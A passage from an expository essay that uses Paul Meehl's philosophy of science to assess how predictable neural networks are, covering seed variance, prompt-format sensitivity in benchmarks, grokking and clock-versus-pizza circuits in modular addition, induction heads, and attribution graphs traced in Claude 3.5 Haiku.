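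Cost limits this at the largest scale. Van der Wal and colleagues stopped at 410 million weights because they couldn't afford ten runs of anything bigger. They mention another group that trained ten models of 7 billion weights from different seeds but did not release the intermediate copies. A developer usually trains one of the biggest models only once, since a second run would cost as much as the first. The developer can still experiment freely on copies of the finished model, or restart from a saved state and train a little further. But nobody can tell from a single run how much of the result was luck, and van der Wal and colleagues warn that conclusions from single runs may mislead.

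### Small differences that grow

Meehl took the term divergent causality from the chemist Irving Langmuir. In a divergent process small differences grow, as when an object in unstable balance leans slightly to the right instead of the left and sets off an avalanche that buries a village. In a convergent process small differences cancel out, as errors do when someone averages many measurements of a table. Meehl thought important divergent processes were more common in the behavioural sciences than elsewhere.

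Training a network is partly one and partly the other. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) trained a small network to sort photographs into ten classes. They stopped at a chosen point, made two copies, changed one very slightly, and then trained both on the same data in the same order. Changing a single weight at the start was enough to send the copies to different solutions. Blends of the two sets of weights, in varying proportions, had a higher loss than either network, which suggests that the copies had settled in separate regions of low loss. Reordering one network's units to match the other's did not remove this gap in loss, so the copies probably differed in how they worked and not just in the order of their units.

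This sensitivity fades fast. The same alteration had much less effect when Kwok and colleagues made it 0.5% of the way through training, and by the halfway point only very large alterations mattered. Networks were far more stable in a second round of training, although for some language tasks a longer first round made them less stable. The copies reached similar accuracy in the end, even though tiny differences determined which solution each one found.

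Something similar happens in language models. At each size, the runs of van der Wal and colleagues mostly had similar accuracy, apart from the two outliers. But their agreement on individual multiple-choice questions was only moderate, with a Cohen's κ of about 0.5, where 1 means that two models always choose the same answer and 0 means that they agree no more often than chance. On a test with four equally popular options, a κ of 0.5 means the same choice on about five questions in eight. These small models got many questions wrong, and agreement is bound to rise as models approach a perfect score. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the probabilities that models gave to the next token. Models with different seeds became more alike early in training, then less alike. After that, the larger models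 slowly became more alike again, with size speeding up the process, but the smaller ones never did.

Chance also affects safety. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports training models further on small datasets, five times for each combination of model and dataset, changing only the seed. The further training made every model more harmful on average. In the most extreme case, a model with a billion weights scored either 0.73 or 0.82 for harmfulness, depending on the seed. A forecast that harmfulness would rise would have been right every time, but Meehl thought such directional forecasts too easy. A forecast of how much it would rise would have had to allow for chance.

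### The same question in different words

The largest measured effects of small changes come from the wording and layout of prompts. Testers often put a few solved examples before a question to show the model what kind of answer they want. In *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) varied only the character separating those examples, trying 30 punctuation marks and symbols. On MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions in subjects from history to mathematics, the gap between the best and worst character was 18.3 percentage points for a small Llama model, 23.5 for a Qwen model and 29.4 for a Gemma model. The experimenters could make any of the three models rank first by choosing the character. A Llama model nearly nine times larger was no less sensitive to the choice.

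OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 78.59% with "@" between the examples and 32.97% with "?". It averaged 69.30% over the 30 characters, with a standard deviation of 8.80, so the question mark was an extreme case. Su and colleagues note that a longer list of separators could widen the gap between best and worst, and adding prompts can never narrow it, so the sampling of situations matters. Estimating how a model usually performs would require a representative sample of the prompts it will receive, which a list of 30 symbols does not provide.

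Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, think models' scores vary with the wording of the instructions largely because of how the tests are usually scored. Many tests are scored by a program that looks for a fixed pattern in the reply, or compares the probabilities the model gives to the permitted answers, and such a program can miss a correct answer in an unexpected form. This is Meehl's response-class problem, since someone must decide which replies count as the same answer. Hua and colleagues tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 wordings of the instructions, and had another language model judge whether each reply meant the same as the correct answer. With this scoring, the standard deviation of one model's accuracy across the wordings fell from 0.28 to 0.005 on a set of school science questions. The average correlation between the rankings of four models under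 different wordings rose from 0.30 to 0.92.

*Format Sensitivity Index* (2026), a study of 140,000 replies from four models, supports the same conclusion. It found that much of the difference in accuracy between formats came from whether the scoring program could read the reply. In Meehl's formula, the scoring rule is an auxiliary assumption about instruments, and here researchers could examine it separately and show that it was faulty.

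The scoring was not the only thing at fault, however. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, better scoring raised the correlation between rankings of the same four models only from 0.15 to 0.50. Hua and colleagues also had people mark the replies to a sample of 50 questions from each benchmark. For 73% of the questions, a model's replies were all right or all wrong under the 12 wordings. On GPQA Diamond the figure was 52%. They present this as evidence of stability, but wording changed the verdict at least once on about a quarter of the questions. As with random seeds, individual answers changed even though the averages held steady. Their wordings also did not include a change of separator. Su and colleagues found that telling a Qwen model which separator to expect raised its score by 14.2 points, which suggests that the model itself had trouble with the layout.

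The models in these two studies date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer models may be steadier. But *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) still describes prompt sensitivity as well documented, and cites a gap of 45.48 points between the best and worst prompts for an older Llama model with 70 billion weights. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends that testers publish their exact templates and settings, and label any ranking that reverses under reasonable changes as dependent on the test procedure. It adds that this evidence comes from tests of ability, so similar effects on safety tests are a reasonable but untested concern.

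Meehl imagined a psychologist who finds a correlation of .50 between a mental test and social class among students in Duluth, and another who finds .34 among students in Tucson. Nobody could say what the difference meant for the theory. Psychologists don't have a full list of the influences that vary between settings, or a formula for how each one affects the result, and they usually don't know the values of the influences in a particular place. A researcher who tests a language model knows the setting exactly, including every character of the prompt. She still lacks the formula, so she can't calculate what score a new prompt layout will produce, but she can measure it in an afternoon. This advantage shrinks with commercial models. Su and colleagues concentrated on open models because a company may process prompts in undisclosed ways or route them to different models.

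### What a benchmark score measures

GPT-4o could answer far more of the MMLU questions with one separator than with another, so it is unclear which score represents its capability. "Capability" is what Meehl called an open concept. Researchers can always add another test to the list of its signs, each sign is only probably linked to it, and its meaning comes from its place in a theory because nobody knows its inner nature. "Deception" is also open. A false statement, a misleading omission or a mismatch between a model's reasoning and its answer might each be a sign of deception or have an innocent explanation. Meehl thought that the exact definition of such a concept, if there ever is one, comes from a more basic science. For networks, it would come from an account of their internal computations.

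Until then, claims about capability depend on tests. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, compare benchmarks with psychological tests and give the logic in one line:

M(F) ∧ A → I

M(F) is the measured performance of a set of models, A is a set of further assumptions, I is the intended conclusion, and ∧ means "and". The structure resembles Meehl's formula for testing a theory and has the same weakness, that a false conclusion doesn't show which assumption was wrong.

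Stronger conclusions from a benchmark score require more assumptions. The weakest conclusion is that the model would do about as well on more questions of exactly the same kind. This holds if the test data played no part in building the model, the items are independent random draws from one population, and there are enough of them. Even the first assumption is doubtful for large language models, because developers train them on so much public text that it may include the test questions. To conclude that a model can classify images in general, one must also assume that the benchmark represents the general task and that other reasonable tests would give similar results. To conclude that a weather service should adopt the model with the best score, one must assume that the score reflects the consequences of decisions based on the forecasts.

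Drawing conclusions from a bad score also requires assumptions. In the Fragile Families Challenge, researchers tried to predict events in young people's lives, and all the models did poorly. Some concluded that lives may be fundamentally unpredictable. Freiesleben and Zezulka reply that this conclusion requires ruling out other explanations, such as too small a sample or a missing important measurement. Inferring from one failed test that a language model lacks an ability likewise requires ruling out other explanations for the failure.

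### Errors shared with psychology

Machine learning researchers also make some of the same mistakes as psychologists. *The worst of both worlds* (Hullman, Kapoor and colleagues, 2022) draws on hundreds of papers to compare errors in experimental social psychology with errors in machine learning, mainly in classification.

| Stage of research | Social psychology | Machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing data | Choices made after seeing which results are significant | Choices made after seeing which results beat rival models |
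| Choosing a model | Neglect of the crud factor | Reliance on shortcuts that fail elsewhere |
| Evaluating it | Searching for statistical significance | Searching for the best score on a benchmark |
| Reporting it | Claims about people in general from a narrow sample | Claims about human-like skills from a narrow task |

The second row has the closest link to Meehl's own work. A network may learn a "shortcut", a feature that correlates with the right answer in its training data but has little to do with the task. Hullman and colleagues relate this to the crud factor because these correlations, like those Meehl described, are real. Shortcuts help a network score well on data like its training data but can cause errors on other data. The last row includes the label "reading comprehension", which can mislead when a model has found the answers without using the text.

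Hullman and colleagues go further and call many claims in both fields irrefutable. In psychology, this is because the predictions are only directional. In machine learning, a typical paper reports that a new method reached a certain accuracy on a certain benchmark. Nobody can refute this with new data, because researchers rarely describe the population behind a benchmark well enough for anyone to draw another sample from it. In the rare cases where researchers have tried, the original claims did not hold up. A typical benchmark paper adds a useful tool but doesn't establish a general fact about learning. "Irrefutable" is a little strong, since someone with the same code and data can check the reported number, but the number is weak evidence of how the method would perform on other data.

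The comparison predates the spread of chatbots, and it catalogues errors without estimating how common they are. It also describes one advantage machine learning has over psychology. When critics show that a method fails a new test, other researchers often change the training so that the next version passes. Hullman and colleagues cite the progress against images altered to fool a classifier. Psychologists can't redesign the people they study. But such a fix can work without anyone understanding why the method failed.

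### Systems in use

So far the network has had fixed weights and has answered one prompt at a time. Two of Meehl's difficulties appear when people use it in the world. The first is feedback, in which a person's behaviour changes how others behave, and so changes the conditions that the person then faces. Meehl thought this could be devastating for research on people. An AI agent, a model that acts over many steps by running programs or sending messages, faces similar feedback when it interacts with other agents, because each agent's output becomes part of the next one's input. Wording can change whether a model answers correctly, so one agent's phrasing can affect what another does. People react to models too, and Hullman and colleagues include such reactions among the reasons why a model's predictions become less accurate after release. A company may be able to log every message, but it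 can't hold its users constant while it changes one thing.

The second is what chemists call autocatalysis, where the product of a reaction speeds the reaction up. Meehl's examples include anxiety, depression and economic failure. Using AI systems to speed up AI research would be another example. In such a process, the effect of a small error in the estimated rate grows with each round.

### Access without theory

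The evidence mostly suggests that neural networks meet Meehl's second condition, exact knowledge of the system's state, but not his first, a rigorous theory. Su and colleagues had every weight of the open models but still had to test all 30 separators to find out which ones hurt performance. They looked inside the models only afterwards, and found that with good separators a model put more weight on the relevant parts of the examples. Kwok and colleagues knew the starting weights, the data and the update rule exactly, but a standard approximation wrongly implied that the distance between their two copies would grow exponentially. Simon and colleagues are optimistic about a future theory, but they call present understanding "primitive" and say that developers still find their training methods largely by trial and error. They think the main obstacle is the complexity of the process.

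For a single known input, a network's own arithmetic is a rigorous theory, since anyone who carries it out gets the same result. Researchers can also test a copy of the network before the original, which psychologists cannot do with people. But this is like setting off one bomb to learn what an identical one will do. It gives no answer for inputs that nobody has tried, or for a model that nobody has trained yet.

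Access does not fully meet the second condition either. The physicists knew from their theory which few facts about the bomb mattered. Nobody knows which features of a model's hundred billion weights matter for whether it will deceive someone. The record is complete, but it isn't yet in the terms a forecast would need, and finding those terms is part of finding the theory. Simon and colleagues note the same problem with training data, which researchers can read in full but can't describe simply. For a system in use, the relevant state also includes requests that users haven't made yet.

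Access makes a theory easier to find, because experiments are easy to run and repeat. Simon and colleagues expect what they call a "learning mechanics", which would make numerical predictions mostly about coarse averages, much as physicists can describe a gas without following each molecule. They accept that it shouldn't try to describe everything. Averages also came out nearly the same from one seed to the next, while individual answers varied. Such a theory could be strong in Meehl's sense and still be unable to predict whether a particular model will give a particular user a harmful answer.

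## Small networks whose workings are known

For a few very small networks, researchers can explain individual answers as well as averages. The best-studied one adds numbers modulo 113, meaning it outputs the remainder after dividing the sum by 113, so 100 + 50 gives 37. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out how it does this and tested their account by removing parts of the network.

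### A late jump in accuracy

The network is a tiny version of the transformer, the design that large language models use. It turns each input number into a list of 128 numbers, called an embedding. Four attention heads, which move information between positions in the input, combine the two embeddings. Then 512 units process the result, and a last step scores each of the 113 possible answers.

Nanda and colleagues trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of inputs and tested it on the rest. They also used weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, so weights stay large only if they keep reducing the loss.

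After about 1,400 steps the network had memorised the training pairs, but for thousands more steps it did badly on pairs it had never seen. Then, at around 10,000 steps, its accuracy on those pairs climbed to nearly 100%. Alethea Power and colleagues reported late jumps of this kind in 2022 and called them grokking. Such jumps are hard to forecast, because someone watching only the test scores would have no reason to expect one.

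### Adding with waves

The network's method resembles adding hours on a clock face with *p* hours. Each number is an angle, and adding two numbers means turning through one angle and then the other. A full turn leads back to the top of the face, so the final position gives the remainder when the sum is divided by *p*.

The embedding turns an input *a* into two values, cos(2πka/p) and sin(2πka/p). Here *k* is a whole number, the frequency, which sets how many times the hand goes round as *a* runs from 0 to *p*. The attention heads and units then combine the values for *a* and *b* according to two identities from school trigonometry:

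cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

This produces the cosine and sine of the angle for *a* + *b*. The last step compares that angle with the angle of each candidate answer *c*:

score of c = cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the angle is zero or a whole number of turns, and here that happens only if *c* is the right answer.

Suppose *p* = 7, *a* = 5 and *b* = 4. The sum is 9, so the right answer is 2. For *c* = 2 and *k* = 1, the angle is 2π × 7/7, a full turn, and the score is 1. For *c* = 3, the angle is one seventh of a turn short of a full turn, and the score is 0.62.

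| Candidate answer | Score at *k* = 1 | Score at *k* = 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| **2** | **1.00** | **1.00** | **2.00** |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |

A single frequency gives the right answer a clear lead when there are seven candidates, but not when there are 113. Whatever the frequency, some wrong answer lies only 1/113 of a turn from the top and scores cos(2π/113), or about 0.998, compared with 1 for the right answer. At frequency 14 it is the answer 8 away from the right one, because 14 × 8 = 112, one less than 113. The network could turn such a small lead into a confident answer only by multiplying the scores by a very large factor, and weight decay penalises the large weights this would require.

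A second frequency helps because it gives high scores to different wrong answers. At frequency 35, the answer 8 away from the right one scores −0.990. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied most closely used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five had equal weight, the right answer would score 5 in total and the best wrong one about 2.6.

The theory therefore explains why the network needs several frequencies, but it does not predict which ones or how many. Four more networks, trained the same way from different random seeds, each ended up with three or four frequencies.

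### Testing the account by removal

Nanda and colleagues altered the trained network in several ways and measured its loss on the test pairs each time. A network that gave every answer the same probability would have a loss of 4.73.

| Change | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Replace 433 of the 512 units with simple wave formulas | 0.00000025 |
| Remove everything from the scores except the five frequencies | 0.00000007 |
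| Keep only the ten signals (a cosine and a sine per frequency) that pass from the units to the scores | 0.00000012 |
| Remove those ten signals and keep the rest | 5.27 |

Some of these tests were much riskier than others. Nanda and colleagues also removed the five frequencies one at a time, and the loss rose significantly each time. The frequencies stood out in the weights, and removing a prominent part of a working network usually does damage, so this result was not very surprising. Like Meehl's directional predictions, the prediction that the loss would rise would probably have come true even if the theory had been wrong about what the frequencies did.

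The prediction that nothing else matters was far riskier. A grid of scores for all 12,769 pairs has 12,769 wave components, and the test removed all but 40. If the network had relied on anything the theory left out, the loss should have risen towards 4.73, but it fell. The prediction would score close to 1 on Meehl's corroboration index, since it allowed only a small part of the range between perfect answers and guessing. The fall suggests that the removed components were noise, but it matters less than it seems because the network already got essentially every sum right.

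Replacing the units with formulas was also a risky test, because the formulas had to do the units' work. But Nanda and colleagues fitted the numbers in the formulas to the same network, which made the test somewhat easier to pass. The four other networks provide a cleaner test. Removing each network's own few frequencies raised its loss to between 6.5 and 11, which is worse than guessing, and removing everything else lowered the loss.

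### Clocks and pizzas

A network can also add correctly by another method. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained networks on addition modulo 59 and compared a standard one-layer transformer with one whose attention heads always gave both inputs equal weight. The standard network worked like a clock. The altered one placed the numbers on circles too, but it took the midpoint between the two inputs and worked out which slice of the circle the midpoint fell in. Zhong and colleagues call this the pizza algorithm. Its scores have an additional factor:

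score of c = |cos(πk(a − b)/p)| × cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

This factor depends on how far apart the two inputs are. When they lie on nearly opposite sides of the circle, their midpoint is close to the centre and its direction gives only a weak signal. In the example with *p* = 7 and *k* = 1, the sums 5 + 4 and 6 + 3 both have the answer 2. A clock gives that answer a score of 1 for both sums, while a pizza gives it 0.90 for 5 + 4 but only 0.22 for 6 + 3.

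Both kinds of network get every sum right when they are intact, so test scores don't distinguish them. If a network keeps only one of its circles, however, a pizza should fail on pairs that are a certain distance apart, while a clock's accuracy should not depend on distance. Zhong and colleagues found that, as predicted, the altered network's accuracy fell to zero at particular values of *a* − *b*, while the standard network's accuracy did not depend on *a* − *b*. The altered network got 32.8% of all sums right with one circle and 91.4% with three, whereas the standard network still got every sum right with three. The standard network's accuracy did vary with *a* + *b*, in a way the clock theory had not predicted.

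These predictions were strong in Meehl's sense, because they specified which sums would fail. Overall fit is a weaker test, because a theory can explain most of the variance and still describe the wrong algorithm. When Zhong and colleagues applied the clock formula to the pizza network's scores, one circle at a time, it explained about 75% of the variance, compared with 99% for the pizza formula. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports a similar check on artificial pizza scores, in which the waves of the clock algorithm explained 81%.

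The choice of measuring tool can also mislead. Researchers who studied networks that multiply modulo a prime found a clutter of frequencies and concluded that the networks must use a different and less interpretable method. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes the clutter to the analysis, which used waves suited to addition. Multiplication becomes addition if each number is written as a power of the same base. Modulo 7, for example, 5 is 3⁵ and 4 is 3⁴, so 5 × 4 is 3⁹, which equals 3³, or 6. Reordering the numbers by their exponents revealed a few clean frequencies and a clock. In Meehl's formula, the assumption that failed was an auxiliary one about the instrument, namely the choice of waves.

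### Which algorithm will appear

Zhong and colleagues could partly predict the algorithm from the network's design. They varied the network's width and how much its attention heads could depart from equal weighting. Networks with strong attention became clocks and those with weak attention became pizzas. The boundary was fairly sharp, and it shifted in favour of pizzas in wider networks. This pattern makes sense because a clock has to multiply its inputs, which attention can do, while a pizza needs only averages and absolute values, which ordinary units compute easily. But Zhong and colleagues drew the boundary from finished runs, so the mechanism explained why stronger attention favours clocks without predicting where the boundary would fall.

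The comparison also leaves out most of Zhong and colleagues' networks. Only 34% of the successful one-layer transformers arranged the numbers in clean circles, and only 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers did. Some of the others used lines or three-dimensional curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for later study. Nanda and colleagues had reported that every network they trained successfully with weight decay, including some with two layers, used a variation of their algorithm. The two findings may conflict less than they seem to, because Zhong and colleagues set a strict standard for a circle and tried many more designs.

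Later work is mixed on how much the algorithm can vary. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that networks without attention had used every possible frequency and transformers far fewer, but it argues that a single abstract algorithm underlies both. *Grokking Can Be Steered* changed the rule that updates the weights and found a clock every time, for addition modulo 31. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) studies a simple network without attention and explains that frequencies compete within each unit during training, and the random starting weights determine which one dominates. With the exact starting weights, it should therefore be possible to forecast the frequencies of such a network. Without them, researchers could forecast at most the type of algorithm, and only for designs that have already been mapped.

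### When the jump will come

Knowing the algorithm allowed Nanda and colleagues to see progress that the test scores did not show. At points during training, they measured how well the network did using only the five frequencies, and how much worse it did without them. The circuit had been forming since about step 1,400, while the network still relied on its memorised answers. At about step 9,400, weight decay began to remove those answers, and the test scores jumped. But they said they could not predict when the jump would come. All five networks had finished memorising by about step 1,400, yet the jump came at a different time in each.

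Their measures also used the five frequencies of the finished network, which nobody knows in advance. They mention that one could instead run the check on all 56 possible frequencies and follow the largest effect. That could show an observer that a circuit is growing, but it would not predict when the jump will happen.

Three studies from 2026 try to predict the timing or the conditions. Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, trained 384 small networks without attention and fitted a formula to the 297 that made the jump:

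time ∝ width^−0.27 × data^−2.04 × (learning rate)^−0.50 × (weight decay)^−0.64

Here the learning rate is the size of each training step and data is the share of pairs used for training. Doubling that share cuts the time by about three quarters, while doubling the width cuts it by about a sixth. The formula explains 73% of the variation in the logarithm of the time. Random starting weights account for a small part of the rest, since reruns with new seeds typically differed by about 8%. A version with extra terms explained 80% when each run was predicted from a fit that excluded it. The formula gives useful forecasts for networks within the range Kataria tested, but its exponents come from the fit and not from any theory. Kataria also warns that the exponents may differ for transformers.

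Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026) derive the delay from a mechanism in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*. A memorised solution needs larger weights than the wave solution, and weight decay shrinks the weights by a steady percentage at each step. The delay should therefore be proportional to the logarithm of the ratio between the two sizes, divided by the rate of shrinkage. When they predicted the delay at the moment a network finished memorising, they were off by 35% on average over 60 runs. This is a real forecast, but it is made partway through training and relies on measurements of the run itself.

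One of Truong and colleagues' own comparisons fits their formula poorly. Networks learning multiplication modulo 97 took about 3.5 times as long to make the jump as those learning addition, which they say the size ratio predicts. The squared size of the weights shrank by a factor of about 24 for multiplication and at least 7.5 for addition. The logarithms of 24 and 7.5 differ by a factor of only 1.6, and the multiplication networks' weights shrank slightly faster, which should have shortened the delay. Something other than the size of the weights must account for most of the difference in delay.

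Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, ask how large a transformer must be before it generalises later than it memorises. They treat training as a race between the two. A small network memorises slowly, so it finds the general solution first and shows no delay. To time memorising alone, they trained networks on random answers, which can only be memorised. They fitted formulas for both times to results on modular division with primes up to 139. Extrapolated to larger primes, the formulas implied that above about 168 no size of network would show a delay in all ten of its runs, and at 197 and 199 none did.

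This is the riskiest of the three predictions because it concerned cases outside the data. Its direction was less surprising, since Nanda and colleagues had already seen a network generalise at once when the prime was 401. The formulas added the figure of 168, which Song and Ye call inexact.

None of the three methods requires knowing whether a network uses the clock or the pizza algorithm. Kataria's formula uses the training settings, and the other two use the size of the weights or the speed of learning. The detailed account of the finished circuit did help researchers understand what they were timing.

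### Heads that copy

Researchers first found induction heads, a type of circuit, in small two-layer transformers, then looked for them in language models, which do many jobs where the adding network does one. Induction heads continue patterns from earlier in the text. If a passage mentions "Paul Meehl" and later repeats "Paul", an induction head makes the model more likely to predict "Meehl" as the next word.

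A previous-token head in an early layer attaches to each token a record of the token just before it, so in "Paul Meehl", "Meehl" carries the record "Paul". When "Paul" appears again, the induction head in a later layer searches for an earlier token with that record, finds "Meehl", and raises the probability that "Meehl" comes next. *Identifying Semantic Induction Heads to Understand In-Context Learning* (2024) calls this search prefix matching and credits its discovery to Elhage and colleagues (2021), who split a head's weights into one part that determines where it looks and another that determines what it copies.

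The account leads to definite predictions. A single-layer network should be unable to do this, because the induction head needs the earlier head's output. The mechanism should also work on meaningless text, since it depends only on repetition. Nanda and colleagues trained a two-layer network on random tokens that sometimes included a repeated stretch, and the loss fell sharply when induction heads formed. They suggest that the fall was sudden because, in random text, neither head is any use without the other. The starting weights probably contain faint versions of both by chance, and each improvement in one makes the other more useful, so progress accelerates.

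In-context learning is a model's ability to use earlier parts of its input to do better on later parts, for instance by picking up a task from a few examples in the prompt. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) argued in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that induction heads play a major role in this ability in general, in large models as well as small ones. In small models made only of attention heads, they could test this by removing the induction heads and observing the result. In larger models, the evidence was mostly that induction heads appeared during the same short stretch of training in which in-context learning improved abruptly, and something else could have caused both.

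They also had to change the definition for large models, where reading the mechanism from the weights is much harder. They defined an induction head there by its behaviour, as any head that copies repeated sequences. Whether such a head works by the two steps known from small models has to be checked separately.

Later researchers did remove the heads from larger models. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) used artificial token sequences with a hidden pattern and set the output of every induction head to zero. Models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights dropped to chance. A model with 3 billion weights did much worse than before but still beat chance, so its other parts could still do the task to some extent. Removing the same number of randomly chosen heads made little difference. Without this control, the drop might only show that models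 get worse when they lose a lot of heads.

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, concluded instead that learning from examples in the prompt depends mainly on function-vector heads, especially in larger models. The output of these heads represents the task that the examples illustrate, such as giving the opposite of a word. Yin and Steinhardt compared the effects of removing function-vector heads and induction heads from models that included a series with between 70 million and 6.9 billion weights. The two kinds of head are distinct, but the same heads often score highly as both. Many function-vector heads had behaved like induction heads earlier in training.

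Part of the disagreement is over what "in-context learning" means. Olsson and colleagues measured how much better a model predicts a token late in a text than one near the start, while Yin and Steinhardt focused on accuracy at tasks shown by examples. Copying helps a great deal with ordinary text, where names and phrases recur, but may help less with a task whose answer isn't in the prompt. "In-context learning" is another of Meehl's open concepts. The account of the two-step mechanism is sound under either measure. The mistake was to assume that understanding this mechanism well showed how much it contributed to a broad ability.

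### From a known part to a forecast

The adding network is an unusually favourable case for predicting a whole network's behaviour from an account of one circuit. Such a prediction assumes that the circuit does the same job on every input and that nothing else in the network competes with it. Both assumptions are easy to check here once training has cleared away the memorised answers, because researchers can list every possible input and no other part of the network then competes with the circuit. Researchers can also use the account to predict how the network will behave after a change that nobody has tried, which they can't learn from running the network as it is.

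But a mechanistic explanation describes one network at one time. At step 5,000, the adding network still got nearly all the unseen sums wrong, and a full explanation of its behaviour would have been that it looks up memorised answers. That was true then but a poor guide to its behaviour 5,000 steps later. Only a researcher who also noticed the unused, partly formed circuit would have expected a change. Simon and colleagues compare interpretability to biology and the theory of training they hope for to physics. The comparison fits here, since nobody could work out how fast an embryo will grow from a perfect anatomy of the adult animal.

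Nanda and colleagues said it was unclear whether people could understand larger models, which use many circuits at once, to the same extent. Induction heads show why larger models are harder to understand. A researcher who knows exactly how a head copies a word must still measure how much a given answer depends on it, and the same is true of each circuit that researchers trace in a commercial model.

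## Circuits traced in large language models

Researchers have to find the working parts of a commercial language model before they can ask what each part does. This was fairly easy in the adding network, where simple wave formulas could replace most of the units. In a large language model, a single unit often does several unrelated jobs. Researchers think this happens partly because the model represents more concepts than it has units, an arrangement called superposition.

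A layer's activations at each token are a list of numbers, 2,304 of them in Gemma 2 2B, a Google model with about two billion weights. According to the superposition hypothesis, this list is the sum of a few active features. Each feature has a fixed direction, also a list of 2,304 numbers, and a strength that changes from token to token. One feature might stand for Texas and another for legal language. A layer can represent many more features than it has numbers, as long as only a few are active at once.

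### Rewriting activations as features

A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that researchers train to find these directions. It rewrites a list of activations as

activations ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Here d₁ to dₘ are the directions and z₁ to zₘ are their strengths, nearly all of which are zero. In the standard version, training lowers this quantity:

loss = squared error + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

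The squared error measures how far the rewritten list is from the original, and λ sets the penalty for using features. Researchers then read the passages that activate a feature most strongly and label it, or have another language model write the label.

Suppose a layer had only two activations and the autoencoder had learned three directions, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The activations (1.2, 1.6) are twice the third direction, but also 1.2 times the first plus 1.6 times the second. The strengths add up to 2 in one version and 2.8 in the other, so the autoencoder will favour the single feature. Since both versions reproduce the activations perfectly, this choice can't be justified from the data. It is right only if the network stores information as a few active features.

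### Tracing an answer

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied a related tool to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. The tool learns to reproduce the output of the model's units using 30 million features, only a few of which are active at a time. Replacing the units with this tool produces a "replacement model" that behaves roughly like the original.

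The replacement is imperfect, so for each prompt the researchers add correction terms that make up the difference. Nobody can interpret these terms, but their size shows how much the features leave out. The researchers also copy over the original model's attention patterns, which determine which parts of the text it draws on, without explaining them. They then calculate how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the output. The result is an attribution graph, a diagram of the steps from prompt to answer. They prune the weak connections and group similar features by hand.

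When prompted for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Haiku answers "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to raise the probability of "Austin". The Dallas features also connect directly to "Austin", so Haiku seems to use a shortcut alongside the two-step route.

A graph describes the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues treat it as a hypothesis about Haiku and test it by changing the activations in Haiku itself. For the Dallas prompt, they suppressed the Texas features and activated California features found with a similar prompt about Oakland. Haiku then answered "Sacramento".

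### Planning a rhyme

The best-known finding concerns a rhyming couplet. Given the first line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Haiku continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Because a language model produces one token at a time, Lindsey and colleagues expected Haiku to write most of the line and then choose a last word that fitted both the rhyme and the sense.

The graph suggested that the model had candidates for the rhyme before it began the second line. The end of "grab it" activated features for words that rhyme with it, and at the line break these activated features for "rabbit" and "habit". The "rabbit" features then raised the probability of "rabbit" at the end of the line. They also activated features for comparisons, which helped to produce the word "like" in the middle of the line. Lindsey and colleagues call this planning, because a candidate for the last word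 is active in advance and influences the words that lead up to it.

To test this, they suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, and Haiku wrote a line that ended in "habit" instead. Activating a feature for "green", which they had found in another poem, could also change the last word. The intervention had an effect only at the line-break token. When they activated either "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, the line ended in the chosen word 70% of the time. In one poem that began with moonlight, the second line had originally ended in "night", which rhymed with "light". With "rabbit" activated, it became "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit", which doesn't rhyme.

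### What the interventions risked

Lindsey and colleagues labelled and grouped the features before they measured the effects of changing them, so these were real predictions. Some were much riskier than others.

| Claim about Haiku | Intervention | Result |
|---|---|---|
| It identifies the state before the capital | Replace Texas features with California ones | "Sacramento" |
| It chooses a rhyme before it writes the line | Activate "rabbit" or "green" at the line break | Line ends in that word in 70% of cases |
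| It finds opposites in the same way in English, French and Chinese | Replace "opposite" features with "synonym" features from an English prompt | A synonym in each language |
| It uses the same features for sums and for dates | Replace the feature for adding 6 and 9 with the one for 9 and 9 | 1995 becomes 1998 |

The prediction that suppressing the "rabbit" features would make "rabbit" less likely carried little risk. It would have come true even if those features merely encouraged the word whenever it was suitable. Intervening at different tokens was a riskier test, because a model that improvised the ending would not be expected to respond to the intervention only at the line break. The 70% success rate was an observation rather than a prediction, since the claim did not imply any particular rate. A rate of 40% would also have supported the claim, because ordinary lines rarely end in "green".

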